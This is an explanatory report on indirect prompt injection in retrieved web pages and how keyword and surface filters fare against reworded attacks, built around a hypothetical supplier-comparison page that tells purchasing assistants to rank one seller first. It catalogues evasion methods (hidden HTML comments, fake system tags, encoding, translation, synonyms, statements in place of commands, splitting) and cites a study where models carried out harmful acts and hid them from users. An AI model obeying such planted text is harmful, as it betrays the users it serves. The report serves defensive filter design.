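# How well keyword and surface filters withstand reworded prompt injections in retrieved text

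## What injected instructions are and where filters act

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read text written by other people. The attacker puts an instruction in a web page, an email or a shared document and waits for an AI system to fetch it during a task for someone else. If the attack works, the system follows the instruction, for instance by recommending one product over another or sending a private file to a stranger. The systems at risk run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting how a given text continues. They include search assistants, email assistants and agents, which can also place orders or run code.

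Developers often put a filter between the fetched text and the model. The simplest kind is a surface filter, which checks a text's words, characters or format but not its meaning or source. It might flag a stock command to ignore earlier instructions, or text laid out like an official notice. An attacker can respond by rewording the instruction while keeping its effect. How much protection remains depends on more than the filter, which covers only one of the several steps a planted instruction must get through before it does harm.

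In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. Most were placed by site owners who wanted to spoil the output of scrapers or catch bots filling in forms. In the study's wider collection of 15,387 cases, about a thousand promoted a product or some other content.

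### How retrieved text reaches the model

A language model on its own has only the information in its training data, so developers add a search step, an approach usually called retrieval-augmented generation. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* illustrates it with a toy application about book preferences. When a user asks for someone's favourite book, an embedding model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The system finds the stored passages with the nearest vectors and combines them with the question and the developer's instructions in a single prompt, which the language model uses to write the answer.

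The problem starts when retrieved text is pasted into the model's prompt. *DSPrompt* (2026), a paper on defending retrieval over image-and-text documents, describes a typical template in which each retrieved document becomes one numbered line, cut to 300 characters, and the lines go to the model with the user's question as a single message. Only a few words of template separate the question from the documents.

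Databases are open to the same kind of confusion through SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine then never interprets the input as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent fix, because internally they do not separate data from instructions and only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to the old telephone network, where callers could whistle control signals down the line until AT&T moved signalling to a separate channel. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI, in discussing its own browser agent, as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

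Vendors rank the parts of a model's input by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarised several vendors' documents and found the developer's instructions near the top, the user's message below them, and retrieved documents and web pages at the bottom with no authority. Training pushes models towards that ranking but does not guarantee it, and *SoK* cites measurements in which widely used models still fail to separate instructions from data reliably.

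### Direct and indirect injection

In the early attacks, known as direct prompt injection, the user typed the hostile instructions. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, showed that simple handcrafted inputs could make GPT-3 abandon the task an application had set for it (goal hijacking) or reveal the application's hidden instructions (prompt leaking). Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the hostile text arrives through retrieval rather than from the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. They found that instructions invisible to a person viewing a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read that page.

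Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data, including anything the system retrieved. An attack is direct if the attacker places text in u and indirect if the attacker places it in d. Either kind succeeds when the response breaks the rules in s or goes against what the user wanted in u.

In a jailbreak, unlike an indirect injection, a user tries to get harmful content out of a model trained to refuse it. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak, but that refusing during an indirect injection also fails the user, whose request is harmless and requires the model to read the data containing the planted text. A filter has a similar problem, since removing the passage can also remove information the user needs, such as a price list.

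### The supplier comparison

In a hypothetical example, a buyer at a firm that needs pressure valves asks a purchasing assistant to compare three suppliers, Norvane, Pellick and Tarrow, on price, delivery time and certification. The assistant retrieves ten pages, including one from a trade directory where any registered seller can post. That page's heading carries a reference number and the name of a standards body that had no involvement with the page. The text has the numbered clauses and flat tone of an official notice. Most of it is ordinary information about valves, but one sentence tells automated purchasing systems to rank Tarrow first.

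The name, the reference number and the notice format are impersonation cues, visible signs that present a text as written on someone's behalf. They are separate from the instruction to rank Tarrow first, which would remain if someone removed them all. A text could also include every cue and give no instruction.

The page could also falsely state that only Tarrow holds a required certificate. A planted false claim like this could work even on a model that treated retrieved text purely as data, as the vendors intend. The model would ignore the order about the ranking but still put Tarrow first because of the certificate. NVIDIA's post includes both sorts of text without separating them. In its medical example, the attacker inserts invented side effects or dangerous dosages, while in its book example, the inserted text is an instruction to set other evidence aside. Real pages also mix the two.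 Khodayari and colleagues found 541 copies, all on one host, of a text that contains both an order for AI systems to disregard their instructions and a claim that its own page is the authoritative source on the topic.

Published success rates for attacks like the one in the valve page vary widely. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in product documents and reports a mean success rate of 62.8% on its procurement task. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize real pages containing planted text, and the models followed it in 81 of 5,200 trials, under 2%. Who wrote the instructions probably explains part of the difference. Researchers designed the product-document attacks, whereas site owners and commenters wrote the others, often crudely and with no particular model in mind.

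### The attacker

The attacker considered here can write on a page the system may read but has no access to the model or its settings. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistants with long-term memory, makes much the same assumption. Its attacker controls outside content but cannot see the system prompt or access the memory store.

Such access is easy to get. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 80.6% of the planted instructions, contributors to hosted platforms such as job boards 17.6%, and people leaving comments or posts the remaining 1.8%. For the valve page, an attacker needs only a seller account. The attacker also has time to rewrite the page every week until something works, which many experiments don't account for.

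### Four points where a check can act

A check can act when a document is indexed, when it is retrieved, before the model reads it, or before the system acts.

Indexing is when a system adds a document to its store. For this stage, NVIDIA recommends length limits, conversion to a fixed format, a search for outliers among the stored vectors, and tight control over who can write to the store. A check at indexing runs once per document, so it can be slow. But it cannot take into account the question that later retrieves the document, and an assistant that searches the live web through someone else's engine has no index of its own to protect.

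*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that acts at retrieval. For each query, the filter takes the 100 best-ranked candidates and gives each a risk score, which combines relevance with signs of search manipulation and the likelihood that the page contains an instruction. It then moves down the list, skipping every page above a threshold, until it has ten. The test used 300 queries over scientific abstracts, with four kinds of crafted page per query. With BM25, a standard keyword ranker, the filter cut the share of crafted pages that reached the top ten from 94% to 16%. It also withheld about 0.6% of clean results, slightly more than the 0.5% it was tuned for. The 16% applies only to familiar kinds of crafted page, because all four had been used during development and no attacker adapted to the filter.

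After the system selects its final few passages, it can still cut, label or convert them before the model reads them. Conversion alone affects how often models follow planted instructions. The 13 models in the web study followed them in 3.9% of trials when the page arrived as plain text and in 1.1% when it arrived as HTML, probably because the markup shows that a sentence was hidden from human readers. The HTML figure is slightly too low because some models could not handle the long inputs, and 20.3% of the HTML trials ended in errors.

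The last point at which a filter can act is after the model has produced an answer or a request to use a tool. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe each attack as an untrusted source paired with a "dangerous sink", such as a command shell or a network connection. A check at this point guards the sink. The check could hold any purchase order until the buyer approves it, but it would do little about the ranking, since a table with Tarrow at the top is a permissible output.

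### What a check goes by

The same checkpoint can rely on different kinds of evidence. A check on wording uses surface features, which on the valve page are the standards body's name, the notice layout and the imperative sentence. A check on meaning uses a semantic detector, a trained classifier or language model that assesses the purpose of a passage and might flag an order to the reader in the middle of a product page. A check on provenance uses information from outside the text about where the passage came from and who could have written or changed it. In this case, the page is on a directory open to any seller, and the standards body's own site carries no such notice. Permissions set what the assistant may do after reading any passage, whatever it contains.

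The "instruction likelihood" in *SearchInject* measures wording rather than meaning, because Zhou and colleagues compute it from single words, word pairs and runs of three to five characters. It caught 75% of instructions from categories outside its training data. Even with the full risk score in place, half of the crafted pages whose request looked like an ordinary question about sentiment still reached the top ten under one of the rankers. That is a bad sign for surface filters, because OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than blunt override commands.

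### The rates and the chain

Four rates describe how a filter and a model perform together.

| Rate | Share of | In which |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | planted passages | the filter flags the passage |
| False-alarm rate | harmless passages | the filter flags the passage |
| Attack success rate | trials with planted text | the model does what the text wants |
| Effective success | trials with planted text | the text passes the filter and changes what the model does |

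A filter with a low false-alarm rate can still create a lot of unnecessary review work. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 3,963 known phrases and found matches on 20,350 pages, and review confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of them. More than half of the flagged pages were harmless, although these amount to only about nine per million URLs searched. The search can't provide a detection rate, because it didn't count instructions that used none of the known phrases.

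None of the four rates covers the whole attack, since the page has to turn up in the search first. The full chain is:

**end-to-end success = P(retrieved) × P(passes the filter, given retrieved) × P(model acts, given passed)**

Pulipaka and colleagues use the same kind of chain for planted memories, which the assistant must store, later retrieve and then act on. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, but end-to-end success ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% in one set of tests across several models.

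Each factor can vary widely. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that planted text not tuned for search never came up under natural queries in 11 standard collections, while text tuned for retrieval came up nearly every time. At the other end of the chain, *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reported that attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs on an agent system. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but achieved no part of its aim. In a small follow-up by Zhou and colleagues with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, their check removed the planted page in 83 of 104 cases. However, they could not confirm any hijacks even with the check switched off, so the results can't be used to estimate how many successful attacks it prevents.

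The word "given" in the formula matters because the passages that get past a filter aren't a random sample. As an invented example, suppose the assistant retrieves 100 versions of the valve page, 50 with a stock command and 50 reworded as procurement guidance. Without a filter, the model acts on 4 of the stock versions and 16 of the reworded ones, an attack success rate of 20%. A surface filter that flags all the stock versions and none of the reworded ones has a detection rate of 50%, but it lowers attack success only to 16% of the 100 versions, because most of the versions it removes would have failed anyway. Multiplying the half that passes by the original 20% would wrongly give 10%. Anyone who combines a detection rate from one study with an attack success rate from another makes the same mistake.

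## Writing rules for brand names, claimed authority and commands

A rule-based surface filter turns a retrieved page into plain text, compares the text with a list of phrases and patterns, and adds points for each match. If the total reaches a threshold, the filter flags the page. The developer's choices at each step determine whether the purchasing assistant's filter catches the valve page with an instruction for purchasing systems to rank Tarrow first.

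### Extracting the text the model will see

The filter has to check the same text that the model receives, which often differs from what a person sees in a browser. The seller could move the ranking sentence into an HTML comment, a note in the page's source code that browsers don't display. A filter that checked only the displayed page would miss it, and an assistant that fed raw HTML to its model would pass it on. Khodayari and colleagues found in their web survey that about 87% of planted instructions were invisible to human visitors. Most of these were in comments, metadata or HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of a page. Others were in the page itself but matched the background colour, lay behind another element or were shrunk to almost nothing.

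Checking too much text also wastes reviewers' time. More than half of the affected pages in the survey carried an instruction in an HTTP header. If an assistant discards headers, these instructions never reach the model, so alarms about them are unnecessary. The simplest arrangement is to run the filter on the final text, after every conversion. But plain text no longer shows which sentences were hidden, so a developer who wants to use that information has to record it before conversion.

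A rule that flagged every hidden comment as an attack would almost always be wrong, even though it wouldn't depend on the attack's wording. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site for sharing software, for text that the site does not display. After they removed routine markers left by known tools, 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. Only 2,281 items had hidden text addressed to AI agents. Of those, two thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks.

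Deleting hidden comments works better than flagging them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. After they stripped the HTML comments, no attack succeeded. Deletion would not help with the valve page, though, because its ranking sentence is in the visible text.

### Normalising and matching

Normalising converts different encodings of the same text to one form, so a phrase list doesn't need an entry for each. The rule engine in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) folds Unicode variants together, collapses extra spaces, and decodes Base64 and URL-encoded text. Standard Unicode folding turns full-width or decorative letters into ordinary ones. It does not turn a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles or remove zero-width characters, so the developer needs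 a table of look-alikes and a separate step to remove those characters.

The filter then searches the cleaned text for fixed phrases, which match only themselves, or for regular expressions, which can match many different strings, such as a verb from one list followed within a few words by a noun from another. Khodayari and colleagues used fixed phrases, but generated most of them from patterns. They collected attack phrases from research papers and industry reports, identified recurring structures such as overriding instructions or changing the model's role, and substituted different verbs, targets and identities. This gave them 3,963 phrases. They searched for all of them at once with the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which reads the text only once, however long the list is.

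The signature library in the layered framework covers three kinds of command: overriding earlier instructions, giving the model a new role, and extracting its system prompt. The sentence on the valve page is only a request for a particular ranking, so it fits none of these. To catch it, the developer has to write patterns for the assistant's own task, such as "rank", "recommend" or "approve" near a term for an automated reader. Those verbs are also common in procurement, so a single match is weak evidence, which is the usual reason for combining cues into a score.

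### Adding up the cues

A simple score is a weighted sum:

**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ; flag the page if score ≥ T**

Here xᵢ is 1 if cue i appears in the text and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight, and T is the threshold. Each cue counts only once, so a long page doesn't score higher just because it repeats a brand name.

For the purchasing assistant, suppose the developer gives 1 point each to an organisation's name, a job title, the format of an official notice, and urgent language. Text that addresses automated systems and orders about the assistant's output get 2 points each, an imitation system message gets 3, and a stock override command gets 4. The threshold is 5. These weights are invented, but a developer working by judgement might well start with similar ones.

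| Page | Cues found | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve page as posted | name 1, notice format 1, address to automated systems 2, order about output 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Valve page without its heading and numbered clauses | address to automated systems 2, order about output 2 | 4 | No |
| Valve page with a false certificate claim in place of the order | name 1, notice format 1 | 2 | No |
| Genuine recall notice with a line for automated systems | name 1, title 1, notice format 1, urgency 1, address to automated systems 2 | 6 | Yes |
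| Security article quoting a stock command | name 1, stock command 4 | 5 | Yes |

The filter catches the original page, but the seller can get the order past it by deleting the details that make the page look official. Lowering T to 4 would catch that version too, but it would also flag every ordinary recall notice with a name, a title, an official layout and a deadline.

To choose T, the developer can run the rules over harmless pages of the kind the assistant retrieves and take the lowest value that keeps false alarms tolerable. The sample has to be large, because even if none of n harmless pages sets off the rules, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless pages with no false alarms.

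A developer can also learn the weights from labelled examples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, includes a logistic regression, which computes the same kind of weighted sum. Among its highest-weighted security and instruction terms, "tool" (5.9) and "internal" (5.8) ranked above "disregard" (5.2). Many software manuals contain "tool" and "internal", and the benchmark links this vocabulary to the model's false alarms.

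In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers trained on loosely assembled data. The classifiers relied on fragments of words like "secret" and "password", which pick out texts about sensitive subjects whether or not they contain an attack. Corll's remedy was to pair attacks with harmless texts of similar language, length, topic and format. The same approach helps when setting weights by hand. A planted notice should be compared with a genuine notice, because comparing it with a random web page would make its layout look far more suspicious than it is.

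### What each cue is meant to show

A rule that checks only a page's text can't use an organisation's name to tell whether the page is borrowing that organisation's identity. The standards body's name is suspicious on the valve page because the body had nothing to do with the page, and establishing that requires knowing who posted it.

A job title or department is supposed to show that someone is claiming the authority to settle a question. Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a scam advert for "military glasses" with hidden text aimed at AI systems that review adverts. The text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert. The company knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed review system.

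The layout of an official notice also suggests that a decision has already been made elsewhere. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases from live websites. In one, a hidden passage contained a copyright owner's purported ban on answering questions about the page and a request for a poem instead. Sewani treats the ban as false, but site owners often hold the copyright in their own posts, so a rule can't assume that every such notice misstates who it comes from.

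An imitation system message copies the tags or control strings that developers use to mark their own instructions. Sewani found one page with fake override tags that directed agents to an administration page, and another with a string imitating an internal Anthropic control token. This is probably the most useful of the impersonation cues, because a page about valves has no reason to contain such markup, though a page for programmers might. Projects on GitHub leave hidden markers for their own agents. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 that recorded approvals or bypassed checks. Anyone able to comment could write a marker that looks exactly like a real one.

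A rule that flags urgency is meant to catch text that pressures the reader to act before checking. Khodayari and colleagues counted urgency and authority together, and found at least one in 2,864 of 15,387 planted instructions, about 19%. Those cases came from 127 of 2,042 hosts. Genuine recall notices are also urgent, and they are among the most important pages to keep for someone buying pressure valves.

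### Why a name is weak evidence

The right weight for a cue depends on how much more often it appears in planted pages than in harmless ones. If the cues are independent of one another, the weight is:

**w = ln(share of planted pages with the cue ÷ share of harmless pages with the cue)**

Suppose that 90% of planted valve pages name a standards body, and that 80% of harmless valve pages do too, since certification is a selling point. Naming a standards body then gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.1. A stock override command that appears on 30% of planted pages and on one harmless page in 100,000 would get a weight of about 10. These shares are invented, but honest product pages routinely name brands and standards bodies, and anyone writing a page can easily add a name.

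If the name and the notice format deserve weights near zero, the valve page scores 4 and passes at the original threshold, so it was flagged only because of those two cues. The cues also aren't independent. A genuine notice usually has a name, a title and a formal layout together, so adding up their points counts one fact three times.

An attacker can also leave the name out. About half of Sewani's ten case descriptions mention no borrowed authority or fake system component. One of these injections, hidden in an HTML comment, gave a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps to complete the transfer. It named PayPal because that was the payment service, so a rule that looked for the brand would have found it, but the text didn't pretend to speak for the company.

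The impersonation cues may still be worth keeping in the filter. Attackers may include them because models are more likely to follow text that sounds official. If so, a filter that forces attackers to drop the official tone weakens the remaining attacks, even if it blocks few of them. Testing this requires measuring how often the model follows the injection without the official tone, which a detection rate doesn't measure. If the model ranks Tarrow first just as often without the heading, the filter hasn't weakened the attack.

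A name is more useful as a reason to run a provenance check on the organisation's own site.

### What phrase searches have found

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Of these, 9,676 came from a set of 1.2 billion Common Crawl URLs, and 2,046 came from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched Censys and Shodan directly for the phrases, so only the Common Crawl pages can give an estimate of how common planted instructions are.

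Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and placement, and judged many of them as a group. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without further inspection, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. That assumption is sensible, but about half of the confirmed instances depend on it. The share of correct matches also depends heavily on copying. On Common Crawl, 48% of the matched pages held a confirmed instruction, but only 285 of the 999 matched hosts (29%) did.

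Nakibly and Babo tried nearly the same method on one month of GitHub text, using a list of 3,721 phrases. After they excluded text written by AI review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of these were false alarms. The list was therefore right about 6% of the time, compared with about half the time for a similar list on the open web. Of the false alarms, 53 matched ordinary English such as "return exactly" or "new instructions", 29 were security reports or discussions quoting attacks, and 12 were tests of filters and detectors.

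In a study published in April 2026, Google ran into the same problem when it searched Common Crawl for popular attack phrases. Most initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used Gemini to judge whether each passage belonged in its document, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data, but few signs of the more advanced attacks that researchers have published. Repeated scans showed a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no totals, so the number of additional pages can't be calculated.

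Sewani lists only four trigger phrases behind the Forcepoint cases and warns that security writers use the same phrases to explain attacks. Palo Alto Networks, for example, opens its article with a notice to AI agents, asking them to treat the contents as educational and not to follow the commands discussed. A rule that flags orders addressed to AI agents would flag this notice, even though it is honest and helpful.

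Like the Common Crawl search, the other surveys started from known phrases and so couldn't count reworded instructions. This also affects how the surveys describe attackers. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they confirmed tried to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases described replacing the task. The valve page, which never mentions earlier instructions, could have been in the collection without being counted. Google's scans could also have shown a decline while the real number rose, if attackers had switched to subtler wording during those months.

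Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, wrote five regular expressions based on published attack phrases before running them on any contracts. The patterns flagged two of 683 commercial contracts (0.29%) and none of 510 contracts in a public collection, though zero alarms in 510 documents is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. They caught only two of the nine planted texts (22.2%), which included stock override commands and similar orders rewritten as contract clauses. Even so, none of the eleven trained detectors in the study beat the five patterns on both false alarms and detection.

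### How rare attacks swamp a good rule

The Common Crawl result is about one planted page in 124,000. This is a lower bound, so one in 100,000 is a fair round figure. Suppose a rule detects 95% of planted pages, far more than the five contract patterns did, and falsely flags 0.1% of clean pages. Of 10 million pages, about 100 would contain a planted instruction, and the rule would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 clean pages, so only 95 of roughly 10,095 alarms, or 0.94%, would be correct.

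In general, if b is the share of pages with planted text, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

**share of alarms that are correct = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)**

Catching more of the planted pages barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even a rule that caught all 100 would be right in only 1% of its alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would raise that share to about 49%. The 3,963-phrase search had a false-alarm rate near that level, which is why roughly half of the pages it matched contained genuine injections. Its phrases are so specific that they seldom occur by accident, but this also means it can easily miss a reworded instruction. Trained classifiers have the same problem with false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, only 7.0% of one detector's alarms and 3.8% of another's would be correct if there were 999 harmless texts for every injection.

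The share of planted pages that a particular assistant retrieves may be very different from the average for the web. Sellers have a direct reason to plant instructions in an open trade directory, and an assistant answering a buyer's question goes straight to such pages. The following table keeps the rule's detection rate at 95% and its false alarm rate at 0.1%, and changes only how common planted pages are.

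| Pages with planted text | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

A developer who doesn't know which row applies can't tell whether an alarm deserves attention. The developer can find out which row applies by checking a random sample of retrieved pages by hand, including pages the rule did not flag. At the rates in the upper rows, the sample must be very large.

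The effect of false alarms depends on how flagged pages are handled. An assistant that makes 1,000 comparisons a day from ten pages each reads 10,000 pages, and the rule produces about ten false alarms. If one page in 100,000 contains planted text, the assistant reads a planted page about once every ten days. A person who reviews every alarm sees about a hundred harmless pages for each planted one and will probably stop reading carefully. If the system drops flagged pages automatically, about ten comparisons a day lose a source, and the missing page might be the only one with Norvane's prices.

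Automatic removal also gives attackers a way to get a page excluded. Anyone who can post a comment on Norvane's product page could include a stock override command. The filter would then remove the page from the comparison, and Tarrow would gain without the model following any instruction. Removing only the affected passage limits the damage if the comment and the price list are in separate passages.

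### Where rules are still useful

Rules take little compute to run. Nakibly and Babo used a program to extract hidden text and remove routine markers. It processed about 4,300 items a second on one laptop-class machine, without calling a model. Corll measured a weighted-sum classifier at under a millisecond per text, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2, a small trained detector from Meta. At that speed, a system can check every passage it retrieves and reserve slower checks for the few that need them.

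When a rule raises an alarm, the reviewer can also see which phrase matched, decide whether the page uses it or merely quotes it, and correct the rule. The same text always gets the same result, and nothing written on the page can override a match. Corll argues that these properties matter most in a check that runs on every request, because a detector that follows instructions is itself open to prompt injection.

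Filter rules are best suited to copied attacks. In the web survey, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions, and the most common one appeared 3,504 times. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about 66% already contained an instruction then, so a list built from published cases can keep catching the same text for months. The protection is modest, since models seldom followed the planted text from that survey, but removing the text has almost no downside.

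## Listing the rewordings a filter has to withstand

A phrase list works against copied attacks, but a seller who wants Tarrow at the top of the table can write a new sentence in a minute. To judge a filter, the developer needs a list of the ways a planted instruction can change and still work. The list has to consist of kinds of change, because there are too many possible texts to list individually. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token sequences at about 10²⁵⁰. The developer can build the list by keeping the attacker's intended result fixed and varying something else.

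On the valve page, the wanted result is a comparison with Tarrow in first place. At least seven kinds of rewording can keep it.

| Rewording | What changes | What stays the same | Rules that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, encoding or language | the symbols on the page | the order and its meaning | lists of plain English phrases |
| Synonyms | the words of the command | the order and its grammar | fixed phrases, and patterns that lack the new word |
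| Description | the grammar of the sentence | the result it points to | rules for imperatives and for text addressed to AI systems |
| Implied authority | names, titles and layout | the suggestion that someone has settled the question | rules for impersonation cues |
| Domain camouflage | vocabulary and tone | the request | rules for out-of-place words |
| Routine step | the apparent purpose of the act | the act | rules for overrides and urgency |
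| Splitting | where the parts stand | the parts taken together | any score for one passage at a time |

A seller can combine several of these rewordings. For each one, the developer also needs to know whether it makes the model less likely to follow the injected instruction, and what a careful reader would still notice, since a better check might use that.

### How published lists divide the same ground

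Damianakis and Psounis also hold the request fixed. They name six other features of a planted text that an attacker can change: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a check can read it, the reason to comply, the situation the text describes, and the form of the response. Each feature has its own class, and together the classes contain 34 techniques. They sorted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, though they were testing their own classification.

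Their classes are based on the model's decisions, so the seven rewordings above fall into different classes. Encoding, translation, synonyms and splitting all count as obfuscation, while indirect phrasing and embedded tasks count as manipulation of the instruction. None of the 34 technique names refers to domain camouflage, which would probably count as rewording plus an embedded task. They also separate authority claimed in prose from authority faked through format, which is useful to rule writers because a rule can match a fake system tag, while a claim of authority in prose can take any number of forms.

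*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts concealment by whether it targets a human reader, a filter or the model's own trained caution. White text on a white background hides an order from people but not from a filter that reads the page source. Misspelling hides the order from a filter, though people can still read it. The paper also lists six standard ways of rewriting a request: paraphrase, a changed structure, misspelled sensitive words, inserted meaningless characters, partial translation and a different style. Testing only these six would miss two of the harder cases for a surface filter, the routine step and the split page.

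Other lists are coarser. *AttackEval* (2026) sorts attacks into three groups, by whether they work through the form of the text, the sequence in which the model reads it, or the model's training to be helpful and safe. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), which covers only attacks typed by users, has five families and gives each message a single label. A single label can't show that an attack combines several techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, the median template combined three techniques from two classes. Only four of the 252 templates that used obfuscation used no other technique. A developer who tests each rewording alone will therefore miss the combinations that attackers usually write.

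### What equal success rates mean for a rule about one cue

It is much harder to find out whether a rewording weakens an attack than to see which rule it gets past. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest comparison of strategies, which comes from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that 13 models would read, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful act and then gave a final answer with no sign of it. The organisers had the vendors' filters switched off, so the success rates measure how the models behaved, not how often attacks would get past a filter.

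The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, and each attempt used about four on average. Success rates by strategy ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%, and most of the strategies closest to the seven rewordings had rates near the overall average.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing that the act is justified | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
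| Embedding the request in legitimate context | 103,305 | 3.4% |
| Explicitly overriding the rules | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Encoding or obfuscating the text | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Presenting the act as necessary for the user's goal | 41,416 | 3.1% |
| Switching language | 1,550 | 1.9% |

By these figures, a perfect rule against explicit overrides would remove 18% of the attempts and, at a success rate of 3.4%, about 1,700 of the 8,648 successes. Four fifths of the successes would remain, and the remaining attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. A perfect rule against impersonation would remove more successes, because more attempts used it, but over half would still get through. Both calculations assume that attackers don't change tactics. In practice, an attacker who lost one of these strategies could switch to another with a similar success rate.

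The equal rates don't prove that attackers can switch strategies without lowering their success rate. Because the tags overlap, one successful attempt can count towards several rows. Success also varied from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a strategy that participants tried mostly on more vulnerable models would look more effective than it is.

### Characters, languages and synonyms

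An attacker can keep every word of the injected instruction and alter only its characters. Normalising the text undoes many of these changes, but no developer can list every misspelling. An attacker can also translate the instruction, which requires no unusual characters. A German sentence passes a filter that lists English phrases, and it may not look odd on a trade directory with sellers from several countries. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* gives an example of an override that is both written in German and hidden in an HTML comment.

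A reader would usually notice garbled words or a block of code in the middle of a valve description. Readers would miss invisible characters, but software can find them easily. These changes may weaken the attack because the model has to recover the instruction before it can follow it, and a small model may fail. Evidence from the competition is mixed. Encoded attempts did as well as the others, while attempts that switched language did worse, though that lower rate is based on only about 30 successes.

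Synonyms change the words of a command but leave it explicit. A pattern with ten verbs, eight adjectives and ten nouns covers 800 commands, but an attacker can evade it with one word that isn't on its lists. Instructions on real pages already vary in this way. When Khodayari and colleagues grouped their confirmed instructions by shared words, they got 363 templates, of which 144 appeared only once. Their phrase search would have missed others. *AttackEval* describes direct overrides as easy to filter, but says subtle phrasings still get past keyword rules.

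Anyone reading the page would still recognise a reworded command as a command. There is little reason to expect rewording to make it less effective against a model, and it could even make it more effective. Damianakis and Psounis argue that the attacks used to train models to resist injections include few reworded examples, so a model may have learned to resist the stock phrase more than its synonyms.

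### How a statement can direct without a command

The philosophers John Austin and John Searle developed speech-act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting. Orders, requests and advice are all directives, or attempts to get the listener to do something. A directive has a propositional content, the thing the speaker wants done, and an illocutionary force, the kind of act the speaker performs by saying it. An imperative verb makes the force explicit, but the force can also come from the situation. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) gives the example of a person who remarks that the music is too loud. The remark is phrased as a statement, but the listener understands it as a request to turn the music down.

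People often prompt chatbots without giving an explicit command. Šekrst and Karlić analysed 2,000 English prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Imperatives fell from 34.1% of directives in 2023 to 28.0% in 2025. About 20% of directives that year were statements, for instance that the user needs a translation, and about 8% were pasted material with no instruction. Among prompts that set a task, 52.0% did not name the requested action, up from 37.1%. Some of these relied on earlier messages, but the 2025 figure was still 44.6% among prompts that opened a conversation.

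An assistant that acted only on imperatives would fail many of these users, so a useful assistant has to infer requests from statements. A planted text can exploit this ability by wording its instruction as a statement. The figures don't show how often that would work, because they describe users, who are entitled to direct the assistant, and a retrieved page has no such authority.

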